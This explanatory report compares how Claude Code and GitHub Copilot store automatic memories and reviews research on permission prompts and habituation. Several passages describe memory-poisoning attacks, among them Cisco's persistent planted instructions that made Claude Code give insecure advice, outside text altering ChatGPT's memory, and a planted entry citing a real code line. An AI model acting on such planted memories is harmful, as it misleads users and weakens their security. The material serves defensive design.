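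## Claude Code and GitHub Copilot: automatic notes with other safeguards

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot both save memories automatically and rely mainly on safeguards other than user approval. Claude Code keeps its notes in files that the user can edit. Copilot's agents compare a stored fact with the current code before using it, and Copilot deletes entries unused for 28 days. This comparison can partly replace user approval for facts about code, but it helps very little with personal preferences.

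### Claude Code: notes in editable files

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instructions the user writes in CLAUDE.md files from "auto memory", which the model writes itself. Auto memory is on by default in sessions on the user's own computer. The model records the user's role and working preferences, corrections, current projects and deadlines, and places to find outside information, such as an issue tracker. It selects what to save based on what could be useful in a future conversation.

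After a save, the interface shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" but not the contents of the notes. The user can type "/memory" to find the notes, edit or delete them, or turn the feature off. The interface also shows a message such as "Recalled 2 memories" when the agent reads notes, which gives the user another chance to check them.

Each project has a memory folder with an index, MEMORY.md, and a separate file for each memory. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the other files when it needs them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still saves an index that exceeds the limit, but prompts the model to rewrite it because the excess won't load next time. When the index is close to the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to merge or drop stale entries. The model could therefore reword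 a line that the user had corrected.

Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps notes until the user or the model removes them, so a note can outlast the conversation that would explain it. Claude Code does record when the model last wrote each note, so a reader can see how old it is.

Cisco found a way to plant instructions in this memory that affected every project, survived a restart and made the agent give insecure advice. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gives special weight. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for that attack but asks how many other tools still trust stored text too readily. The agent can still save a planted note, but the note now carries less authority.

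### Copilot: facts that cite the code

GitHub first offered Copilot's memory as an option that subscribers had to turn on (GitHub, *Copilot memory early access for Pro and Pro+*, 2025). By March 2026, it was on by default for individual plans (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In organisations, an administrator has to allow it first.

In an engineering post, GitHub (2026) explains that it considered a background service to merge duplicate memories, resolve conflicts and remove old entries, but decided this would be complicated and expensive. Agents would also still have to reconcile the memories with the branch (a parallel version of the code) they were working on. GitHub therefore chose to have agents check each memory when they need it.

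Each Copilot memory must contain its evidence. In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a change that updates a version number in three files. It stores the fact that the three numbers must match, along with a reason and a citation to the relevant line in each file. Another agent that later changes one of the numbers will see that it has to change the others.

### Two entries, one of which the code can confirm

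Suppose an agent discovers that a project's tests fail unless Redis, a data-storage program, is running on the same machine. With Copilot's method, the memory works as follows:

1. The agent stores "Tests need a local Redis server" and cites the line in the test settings that contains the server's address.
2. When a new session starts, Copilot adds the repository's most recent memories to the agent's prompt.
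3. Before relying on the entry, the agent opens the cited line on its current branch.
4. If the address is still there, the agent can use the entry and renew it. If the team has replaced Redis, the agent should store a correction.

A developer who approved this entry in March could not have known that the team would drop Redis in May. The check in May catches the change without taking any of the developer's time, so it works better than approval for this kind of error.

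It also shows the model the current code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test on 17 examples in which models received outdated code snippets. Adding the current snippets lowered the rate of incompatible output by 47 to 65 percentage points, even though the outdated ones remained.

An agent may also store a preference that no file in the project can confirm, such as "The user dislikes long explanations". GitHub says that Copilot may cite the user's own words for a preference and uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. A quotation can prove that the user once typed "shorter, please", but they may have been in a hurry that day. The user could quickly say whether the preference is real.

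Claude Code's notes are mostly of this second type, which the agent can't check against the code, because Anthropic designed it to skip anything the model can derive from the code, such as file paths and architecture. This prevents many outdated notes, because the agent reads the current files instead. Claude Code will still save the Redis requirement if the user asks it to. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating any retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it, and points out that Claude Code can search and read the project's files to do so. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a required check like Copilot's.

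Even a fact about code can be hard to confirm if it is really a rule. In GitHub's version-number example, the cited lines show that three numbers match, but not that they have to. If a developer then changes only one of them, GitHub wants Copilot to flag the two missing updates, but it also encourages agents to correct any memory that the code contradicts. Someone on the team would have to say whether the developer broke a rule or the team never had one, because the three files don't show which is true.

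### What GitHub measured

GitHub ran A/B tests in which some users had Copilot with memory and others had it without. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code-review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

In a separate test on past code changes, memory increased the precision of Copilot's reviews by 3% and their recall by 4%. Precision usually means the share of reported problems that are real, and recall the share of real problems that are reported. Both improved even though the memory store was fairly messy, because GitHub had deliberately included many memories from abandoned branches.

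The results are good evidence that automatic memory helps with code, but they don't show that it beats approved memory, because GitHub didn't test a version with approval. Such a version might have kept most of the seven-point gain if developers had approved good entries promptly, or lost nearly all of it if they had ignored them. Copilot began storing user preferences in May 2026, after these results (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026), so the results apply only to entries that agents can check against code.

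GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions in every test case and stored corrections. This is encouraging, but a bad citation is one of the easier signs to spot. An attacker could cite the real line with the Redis address and add a claim that the line doesn't support, such as that developers may safely turn off the server's password.

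Copilot has other limits on planted memories. Only activity by someone with write access to a repository can create facts about it. An outsider's rejected code change might still supply a fact, but the agent should later discard that fact because the code it cites never became part of the project.

### When agents don't check

A citation is useful only if the agent checks it. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot uses only validated facts, but its engineering post describes the check as an instruction to the agent. If the software doesn't enforce the check, the protection depends on the model's judgment, as ChatGPT's protection against web pages did in Rehberger's tests.

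Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how models choose which memories to check. Each model inherited six short business memories and could look up the sources of two before deciding. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models looked up that memory's source in only about one case in five, and roughly three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated rule. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on the prohibition's source, decisions consistent with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

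Copilot's agents don't face such a tight limit, since GitHub found that reading the cited lines added no significant delay. With four lookups instead of two, Nakayashiki's models chose the critical source 88.7% of the time. In another version of the test, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise memories that restrict a possible action solved most of the problem even with two lookups. Instructions like GitHub's can therefore work, but a company that relies on them should measure how often its agents open the citations.

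Agents also don't reliably repair outdated text that they come across. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. In one project, the line told them to run tests in a folder that had since moved. The agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs, then worked around the problem and nearly always fixed the bug. No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, though some of these used corrected files or files without the line. GitHub's agents did correct the planted memories, probably because GitHub had told them to.

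In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated line, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first attempt to verify its fix ran no tests, but the computer reported that the command had succeeded. An agent can therefore act on a false memory, get no error and conclude that the memory was right.

Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey of 356 repositories, 23% of which had instruction files with possibly outdated references to code. People had written these files, so human authorship didn't keep them accurate. Approving memories before saving them would have the same weakness unless someone reviewed them again later.

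### Undo and expiry

Easy reversal limits the damage from a false memory only if someone notices the error. If a wrong note wastes five minutes every working day, a user who reads the notes each Friday loses 25 minutes, while one who never reads them loses five minutes a day for as long as the note lasts.

Some users never look at their automatic notes, and even attentive users can lose track of them. In *Your AI assistant’s memory should belong to you* (2026), a developer who had already published advice on project memory describes checking his own Claude Code setup and finding seventeen files in one memory folder, then eighteen more elsewhere. He also recommends asking whether a user can recover the previous version of a note after a bad change. Claude Code's notes are ordinary files outside the project, so Git doesn't track them unless the user arranges it.

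Users can sometimes fix a mistake without opening the folder, because Claude Code, like the agent in the dairy example, can replace a wrong note when the user corrects it in conversation. This depends on the user seeing the note's effect, so it fails when the agent leaves something out without saying so, such as a security check that an old note described as unnecessary.

| | Claude Code notes | Copilot facts about a repository | Copilot preferences |
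|---|---|---|---|
| Check before use | No required check described | The agent compares the fact with the cited code | The agent judges whether the preference still applies |
| Expiry | None | After 28 days without use | After 28 days without use |
| Who can use the entry | Claude Code on the same machine | Anyone with access to the repository and Copilot Memory | Copilot, when working for that user |
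| Who can delete it | The user or the model | Repository owners | The user, and administrators on business plans |

Being able to delete a false entry is more useful when memory is shared, because one attentive owner can remove it for everyone. But sharing also lets a mistake from one person's session reach the whole team. Asking Copilot to forget an entry does not delete it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the agent only votes the entry down, and the user must go to GitHub's settings to remove it permanently.

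Expiry is automatic, but it removes unused entries rather than false ones. Copilot may restart the 28-day timer whenever it successfully validates and uses an entry. A mistaken preference that affects every answer could therefore last indefinitely, while a correct instruction for a quarterly release would disappear between releases. Losing a correct entry also creates extra work for the agent. With the test instruction removed, Sonnet 5.5 needed as many steps as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself.

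### Agents that work alone for hours

Suppose a developer gives an agent a long task at 6 p.m. and goes home. At 6:20 the agent requests approval to save the Redis requirement to memory, and waits. When the developer returns at 9 a.m., the agent has done only 20 minutes of work. People who run several agents can have several waiting at once, and VS Code now shows which sessions need the user first, according to release notes from GitHub (2026). Answering from a phone would shorten the wait, but the developer would have to keep checking it all evening.

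Copilot's command-line tool asks before some memory writes. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that tells the user whether an entry will be private or visible to everyone working on the repository. This is useful because a user might accept a personal note but not want to impose it on colleagues. However, GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that the user can answer "don't ask again in this repo", which removes the need to approve later memory updates there. GitHub also offers a mode in which a language model approves requests it judges safe. For scripts that run Copilot unattended, GitHub requires a setting that lets every tool run without confirmation.

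Staged memory would avoid the overnight wait, as it could have for Cursor's automations, but other sessions couldn't use the Redis entry until the developer approved it. That delay can duplicate work in Copilot, where several agents share the same memories. If five of them worked on the project overnight, each might have to discover the Redis requirement for itself. But if the entry were false, leaving it as a draft would keep the mistake from the other four.

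## Permission prompts: what repeated requests do to attention

Approval protects memory only if people read what they approve, and they tend to read less carefully when prompts appear often. This decline in attention is called habituation. In studies of coding agents, phones and browsers, people rejected from 14% to 93% of bad requests. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for memory approvals. The ChatGPT audit suggests that approving each memory would take an average user only a few minutes in total, so the larger problems are interrupted concentration and declining attention.

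### How often people approve Claude Code's requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code on most plans asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that March, says users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful, because the mix of users and commands may also have changed.

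Anthropic also found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

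That can work well for code, where a failed test or a strange file may appear within minutes, but it works badly for memory. A false entry may have no visible effect until a later session, so the user has no reason to interrupt when the agent saves it.

Frequent approval doesn't necessarily show trust, either. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A product that stopped asking after 20 quick approvals could therefore be responding to fatigue rather than trust.

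### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

As with memory drafts, people may approve most commands because most are sound. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A user who reads every request and rejects only the 30 bad ones approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones.

To distinguish these users, researchers have to know which requests are bad and measure what share of them people reject. They also have to count the good requests people reject, because someone who refused everything would catch every bad request but get no work done.

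Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is an indirect sign of inattention. People may read a plan more carefully because it explains what the agent intends to do. But a plan is probably also more likely than a single command to need changes, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for them.

Anthropic also measured how often people reject bad requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

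Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so some of the drop could come from which testers got that far.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary use. Anthropic also published the figure to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment, but people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

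Participants did much better in the experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 people who used ordinary permission prompts each saw requests for the same seven actions that went too far, and they rejected about 60% of these requests. Seeing seven bad requests instead of one may have kept them alert, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

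### Android permissions that few people read

People were ignoring permission requests long before AI agents existed. In 2011, Android displayed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in person for *Android Permissions* (2012). Of those surveyed, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

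To check this without relying on people's own accounts, the researchers asked each person in the smaller group to install a coupon app on their own phone, then asked what the previous screen had contained. Of the 24 people they could assess, four had looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the permissions list but hadn't looked at it, though three of them said they used to. The remaining ten didn't know the list existed. One woman used to worry about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

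People who read the list could still misunderstand it. Only eight of the survey's 302 respondents correctly answered all three of their questions about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. Vague labels on memory prompts could cause similar confusion.

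The lists did help some people. Five of the 25 could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that a careful minority like this could protect everyone else by writing app reviews. The same approach could work for Copilot's shared memories, but nobody else reads a person's private memories, so the user has to catch the mistakes alone.

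### Habituation over days and weeks

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the same people over time and explained habituation as a kind of learning. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it. If a later warning seems to match, the person unconsciously relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning on the screen.

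In the first experiment, 15 people viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Activity in brain areas that process vision fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also paused at fewer points on each image, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

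Participants in the scanner experiment saw 260 images a day, far more than they would in ordinary life, and the experiment didn't measure whether they obeyed the warnings. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an unfamiliar app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or to record from the microphone at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

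At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the third week, those whose warnings always looked the same were rejecting only 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance, for example with new colours or animations, were still rejecting 76%.

These students knew what to look for and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, so habituation doesn't require hundreds of prompts. But each time they refused, they had to find another app before they could finish the day's task, so some of the decline may have come from impatience with the task rather than habituation.

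Changing the appearance of memory prompts might help users keep noticing them. This would work best for entries that could do serious harm, such as payment instructions. If an assistant animated every request to save "User likes short emails", people would probably get used to the animation too. An eye-catching prompt also doesn't help the user judge whether a plausible entry is true.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

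Warnings can work even when millions of people see them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly from May and June 2013. Firefox users continued past only 7.2% of warnings about malware (harmful software) and 9.1% of warnings about phishing sites, which try to trick people into giving up information. In Chrome the figures were 23.2% and 18.0%. Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so the figures approximate how often people accept something dangerous.

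People were much more willing to click through certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. They continued past 70.2% of these warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. Many are false alarms caused by a badly configured site, in which case continuing can be the right decision.

Another difference between the browsers was that Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone avoids one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same choices. Repeated requests for the same harmless command could raise an agent's approval rate in the same way.

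The study did find signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often than the expired-certificate error (81.8% versus 57.4% of the time), and they did so more quickly. But some people who clicked through were clearly thinking about it. When Firefox users opened the dialog to accept a certificate, they unticked the option to make the exception permanent 21.3% of the time.

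Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so a memory prompt should show the exact entry and its source without making the user open a link. In Firefox, 84% of people who had clicked twice to get past a certificate warning also clicked the third time, so a second "Are you sure?" would probably stop few careless approvals.

Explaining what an approval will do may help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that showed what an agent's next action would lead to, given its earlier actions. People who used it decided faster than people who saw the same evidence in a log. They also made fewer unsafe approvals, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference. In the dairy example, a prompt could add "Future meal plans will leave out dairy until you change this," which would give the user a better chance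 of noticing the missing end date.

The table gives the share of bad requests that people refused, or warnings that they heeded, in the studies that measured it.

| Study | What people had to refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary coding prompts | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Agent actions that went too far | 60% |
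| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | Apps with forbidden permissions | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
| Vance and colleagues, varied warnings | Apps with forbidden permissions | 87% at first, 76% after three weeks |
| Akhawe and Felt, Chrome | Sites with malware | 77% |
| Akhawe and Felt, Firefox | Sites with malware | 93% |

The malware warnings were full-page messages urging people to leave, which was nearly always good advice. Memory prompts can't use the same approach because most proposed memories are accurate. An assistant that urged users to reject each one would usually be wrong, and people would learn to ignore it.

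### How often memory approval would interrupt

In the audit by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT made 2,050 memory writes in conversations that contained 22,971 user messages. Asking for approval each time would have interrupted users roughly once every 11 messages, or about 32 times for each person with memories.

These figures cover only conversations in which ChatGPT saved something, so the rate across all conversations would be lower. The 65 people with memories had at least 6,500 conversations in total, and ChatGPT saved something in at most about one in six of them.

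If reading and answering each prompt takes five seconds, the average person would spend 160 seconds on approvals for a history covering at least 90 days of active use. At 30 seconds each, the total would be 16 minutes. If ChatGPT had proposed one memory after every message in these conversations, each person would have faced about 353 prompts, which would take half an hour at five seconds each.

Regaining concentration could easily take longer than the approvals themselves. Someone fixing a bug has to stop and consider whether "User prefers pnpm" is true of all their projects, then find their place in the code again. If that added a minute each time, 32 prompts would take about 35 minutes instead of three. Staged memory avoids most of these interruptions, but users may neglect the drafts.

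The effect on attention is harder to predict. The students who installed apps saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, while 32 memory prompts would be spread over at least three months. People would often have days to recover between memory prompts, so these prompts alone might cause less habituation.

However, an agent may ask about many other things. Copilot's command-line tool asks permission for both commands and memory updates. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people remembered their answers to previous warnings and applied them to new ones, even when the risk was different. A memory request that arrives after 50 requests to approve routine commands could therefore get very little attention.

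People in the audit had an average of nearly three entries with little or no support. If they caught 13.6% of these, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, most users would probably catch none. A 60% rate would mean catching about two. Approval could be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on which rate is closer to how people review memories.

### Where memory prompts differ

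Memory prompts should be easier to understand than many requests from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. "User likes Nirvana" has no hidden contents like that, and the user knows better than anyone whether it's true.

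This also limits how far Anthropic's comparison with auto mode applies to memory. A model can detect a dangerous command from its likely effects, but it can't infer a person's taste in music unless they have revealed it. An automatic check may therefore be better than a tired user at stopping destructive commands but worse at rejecting a memory that misstates the user's preferences.

People also have less reason to approve a memory without reading it, because refusing one normally lets the current task continue. Refusing a command can stop the agent's work, and the students who refused an app had to look for another. Someone who wants to dismiss a memory prompt can click "No" as easily as "Yes", so careless answers may discard good memories as well as save false ones. This is another reason to count the good entries that people reject.

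The delay before a false memory does harm makes users less likely to read approval requests carefully. A user who carelessly approves a destructive command may lose a file immediately and remember the mistake. But if they approve the false memory "User does not eat dairy," they still get a good breakfast plan that day. By the time the entry causes a problem, they may have approved many others without apparent harm, and may not connect the problem with that approval.

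Memory prompts also keep the same frame while the sentence inside changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. Memory prompts would usually be much further apart, but someone approving a batch of 20 drafts would see them in similarly quick succession.

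### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how well people catch false entries when an assistant asks them to approve its memories. Zhang and colleagues asked interviewees whether they had noticed memory updates and what they did about them, but recollections aren't enough to calculate a rejection rate. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests how well models decide when to save a memory, verify it or ask the user, but not how well users answer.

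A direct experiment could use drafts from participants' own conversations, with their consent, and mix in a known number of false ones. Researchers would measure how many false drafts people reject and how many accurate ones they keep, then compare people who see a few drafts a week with people who see several a day. The false drafts should include plausible preferences as well as obvious mistakes such as "The user is 102 years old". The experiment should run for at least as long as the three-week app study, since a single session could miss most of the decline in attention.

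## Proposals for asking only when it matters

If frequent questions wear down the user's attention, an assistant should ask only about entries where the answer is likely to matter, and save or drop the rest on its own. Researchers have proposed sorting entries by usefulness, source or sensitivity, or by how hard a mistake would be to undo. Sorting by source is the most promising way to stop planted memories, because software can often record where text came from more reliably than it can judge whether the text is true. None of the proposals below measures how likely the user is to notice a mistake, though that largely determines whether asking is worthwhile.

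### Save, ask or drop

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers a single proposed entry and uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the entry is bad.
- L is the loss if a bad entry persists.
- B is the benefit of a good entry.
- c is the cost of asking.
- d is the chance that the user rejects a bad entry.
- f is the chance that the user rejects a good one.

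The three choices then have these values:

Save silently = (1 − p)B − pL

Ask = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Don't save = 0

Suppose L = 20, B = 2, c = 0.5 and f = 0.1, so a bad entry does ten times as much harm as a good one does good.

| Situation | Save silently | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry, attentive user (p = 0.05, d = 0.8) | 0.90 | 1.01 | Ask |
| Ordinary entry, tired user (p = 0.05, d = 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.51 | Save silently |
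| Entry from an untrusted page, attentive user (p = 0.5, d = 0.8) | −9.00 | −1.60 | Don't save |

Asking is better than saving silently when pdL is greater than (1 − p)fB + c. For the ordinary entry, the user must catch more than 69% of bad entries. As a rough guide, the students in the three-week app study began above that level, at 87%, but those whose warnings never changed ended below it, at 55%. Anthropic's testers were far below it, at 13.6%.

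The answer also depends heavily on p. In the ChatGPT audit, Dash and colleagues found that 4% of entries were unsupported or contradicted and another 5% were weakly supported. If only the first group counts as bad, p is 4%, and silent saving is worth 1.12 and asking 1.07. If both groups count, p is 9%, and silent saving is worth 0.02 and asking 0.78. A designer would struggle to measure p precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

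*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the burden of asking into the interruption and the time the user spends answering. Staged memory avoids most of the interruption. If it lowered c from 0.5 to 0.2, the user would need to catch only 39% of bad entries for asking to be worthwhile. But a draft has no value if nobody reviews it, so even an attentive user would have to review more than two thirds of the drafts for staging to beat silent saving.

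The formulas leave out the user's chance to edit an entry, so they understate the value of asking. They also treat each question separately, but a question about a trivial entry today may lower d for an important one tomorrow.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

The general choice between acting, asking and doing nothing comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz worked on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut prepared the appointment if the probability was high, asked if it was lower, and did nothing if it was very low. It chose the option with the highest expected value, which produced one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

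The memory example has two thresholds as well. With an attentive user, the assistant should save silently if p is below about 4%, ask if p is between 4% and 22%, and drop the entry if p is higher. With a tired user (d = 0.3), the middle range disappears, because either saving or dropping the entry is better than asking, whatever the value of p.

Horvitz also took the user's attention into account. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, so LookOut should then require a higher probability before acting. He measured how long people read a message before opening their calendar, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared.

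LookOut came with default values for each outcome, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. It could also learn from what users did next, since someone who wanted an appointment would soon open the calendar. A memory system gets much less such feedback, because a false entry may not affect anything for weeks. Few users could estimate the harm from a false memory numerically, so a simple choice between more and fewer questions would probably suit them better than setting values.

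*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option, "assist", in which the agent offers a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. Staged memory is similar. The paper also warns against automatically trying to maximise acceptance, which is good advice for memory too.

### AdaMem: learning what the user wants kept

AdaMem is designed to learn which facts matter to a particular user. It stores a written policy for each person the user deals with, such as "keep the manager's final decisions" or "keep the partner's emotional reactions". A language model revises these policies based on the user's feedback, and the model that writes memories is supposed to follow them.

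*AdaMem* reports a test on five invented stories, each with ten weeks of conversations, six recurring characters and 100 questions. Adding the policies to the Mem0 memory system raised the share of correct answers from 80.0% to 84.35% and reduced the number of stored entries by 9.27%. These are averages over two language models and two types of feedback. The best combination gained 9 points on these stories but only about 1.5 points on 20 new ones.

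AdaMem learned users' rules much better than it followed them. When users stated what they wanted remembered, its policies' agreement with their preferences rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. But AdaMem left out only 20.1% of the details it was supposed to ignore, compared with 10.9% for Mem0 alone. If a user wanted to keep only their manager's final decisions, AdaMem might record that rule correctly and still store the rest of the meeting.

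In AdaMem, the user sets the standard only through feedback. When users corrected wrong answers without explaining what they wanted kept, 46.1% of the substantive policy changes moved away from their real preferences. AdaMem applies these changes without asking. Approval could be more useful for policy changes than for single entries, because a policy takes about as long to read as an entry, and a wrong one can affect hundreds of later memories.

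The details that AdaMem should have ignored were unwanted rather than false, so the test can't show whether a policy would keep out a planted memory. A planted memory that looked like something the user wanted could well get through.

### A-MAC: a score for each entry

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose a system called A-MAC that gives each candidate entry m a score:

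S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

U is the entry's likely usefulness, C is how well the conversation supports it, N is how much it differs from existing entries, R is how recent it is, and T depends on the type of information. Stable preferences get a higher T than passing moods. The weights w add up to 1. A-MAC saves the entry if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.55 after trying different values on labelled conversations.

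A-MAC scored 0.583 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.541 for an earlier system called A-mem. A-MAC also took 31% less time per candidate, because it uses a language model only to judge usefulness and calculates the other four scores with simpler methods.

A-MAC's precision was only 0.417, so about 58 of every 100 entries it saved were labeled not worth keeping. On the data used to choose the threshold, making it stricter, from 0.55 to 0.65, lowered precision from 0.410 to 0.368 and lost more than 40% of the good entries. Saving every candidate would have scored 0.529 on the same data, not far below the 0.571 A-MAC achieved at its best threshold.

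The overall F1 score of 0.583 also needs some caution. A-MAC scored 0.482 on the test set's personal conversations and 0.338 on its professional ones, and the F1 score for a whole set has to lie between the scores for its two parts. The 0.583 must therefore come from a different calculation, which the paper doesn't explain.

Developers control A-MAC's threshold through the labels they train it on. They optimise for F1, which counts a wrong bank account and an unnecessary note about a band as equal mistakes, so A-MAC has no equivalent of L in the illustration.

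It would also be a weak defence against the planted oat milk entry, which looks like a stable preference. The entry would get a high type score, and type was by far the most influential factor. The support score measures overlapping words, so it could be high too if A-MAC treated the recipe page as part of the conversation.

A-MAC never asks the user anything. A developer could add a question for scores near the threshold, as LookOut did for middling probabilities. But a score near the threshold may only mean that an entry isn't very useful, while a plausible planted entry could score well above the threshold and be saved without the user being asked.

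Other designers have chosen opposite defaults for doubtful entries. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that uses a model to score whether the speaker explicitly stated a lasting fact or asked it to remember one. It adds the fact to the user's profile only if the score reaches 0.8. It would keep "I usually spend forty dollars" but treat "only sixty tonight" as part of that evening's task. *PIA* (2026) describes a health assistant instructed to save when in doubt, because a missed fact, unlike a redundant one, is lost for good. That is a good reason to tolerate duplicates, but a false symptom in a health record could do much more harm than a duplicate.

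All these systems would work better with a reliable estimate of p. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested three models on whether they could tell if the conversation history supported each of 391 labelled entries. The models rejected unsupported entries inconsistently. An assistant that used such a check to decide when to ask could therefore fail to ask about the entries that most needed it.

### Rules based on source

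After showing that outside text could change ChatGPT's memory, Rehberger recommended in his Embrace The Red post that applications stop running tools automatically once untrusted content enters a chat. If they run tools anyway, he wanted users to see what would happen and decide whether to proceed. The developer sets this rule, and the software can enforce it without judging whether a memory entry is plausible.

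A rule that applies to the whole chat would block good entries too. In the breakfast example, blocking all memory writes after the agent read the recipe page would stop the Meadowlark entry, but it could also stop the agent from saving the user's own remark about dairy. Under such a rule, an agent that reads web pages or email in most sessions would remember very little.

Recording the source of each entry is more precise. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a memory store that accepts entries from only five types of source, each with a valid digital signature. It rejects text that the model made up or that came from an untrusted tool. Claims from the web can enter as inferences if enough independent sources support them, and copies of the same article don't count as independent. The required evidence depends on how hazardous the claim is and what the agent will do with it, with a separate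 standard for irreversible actions. This could work for public facts such as a shop's opening hours, but websites can't confirm a user's personal preferences, such as which oat milk they like.

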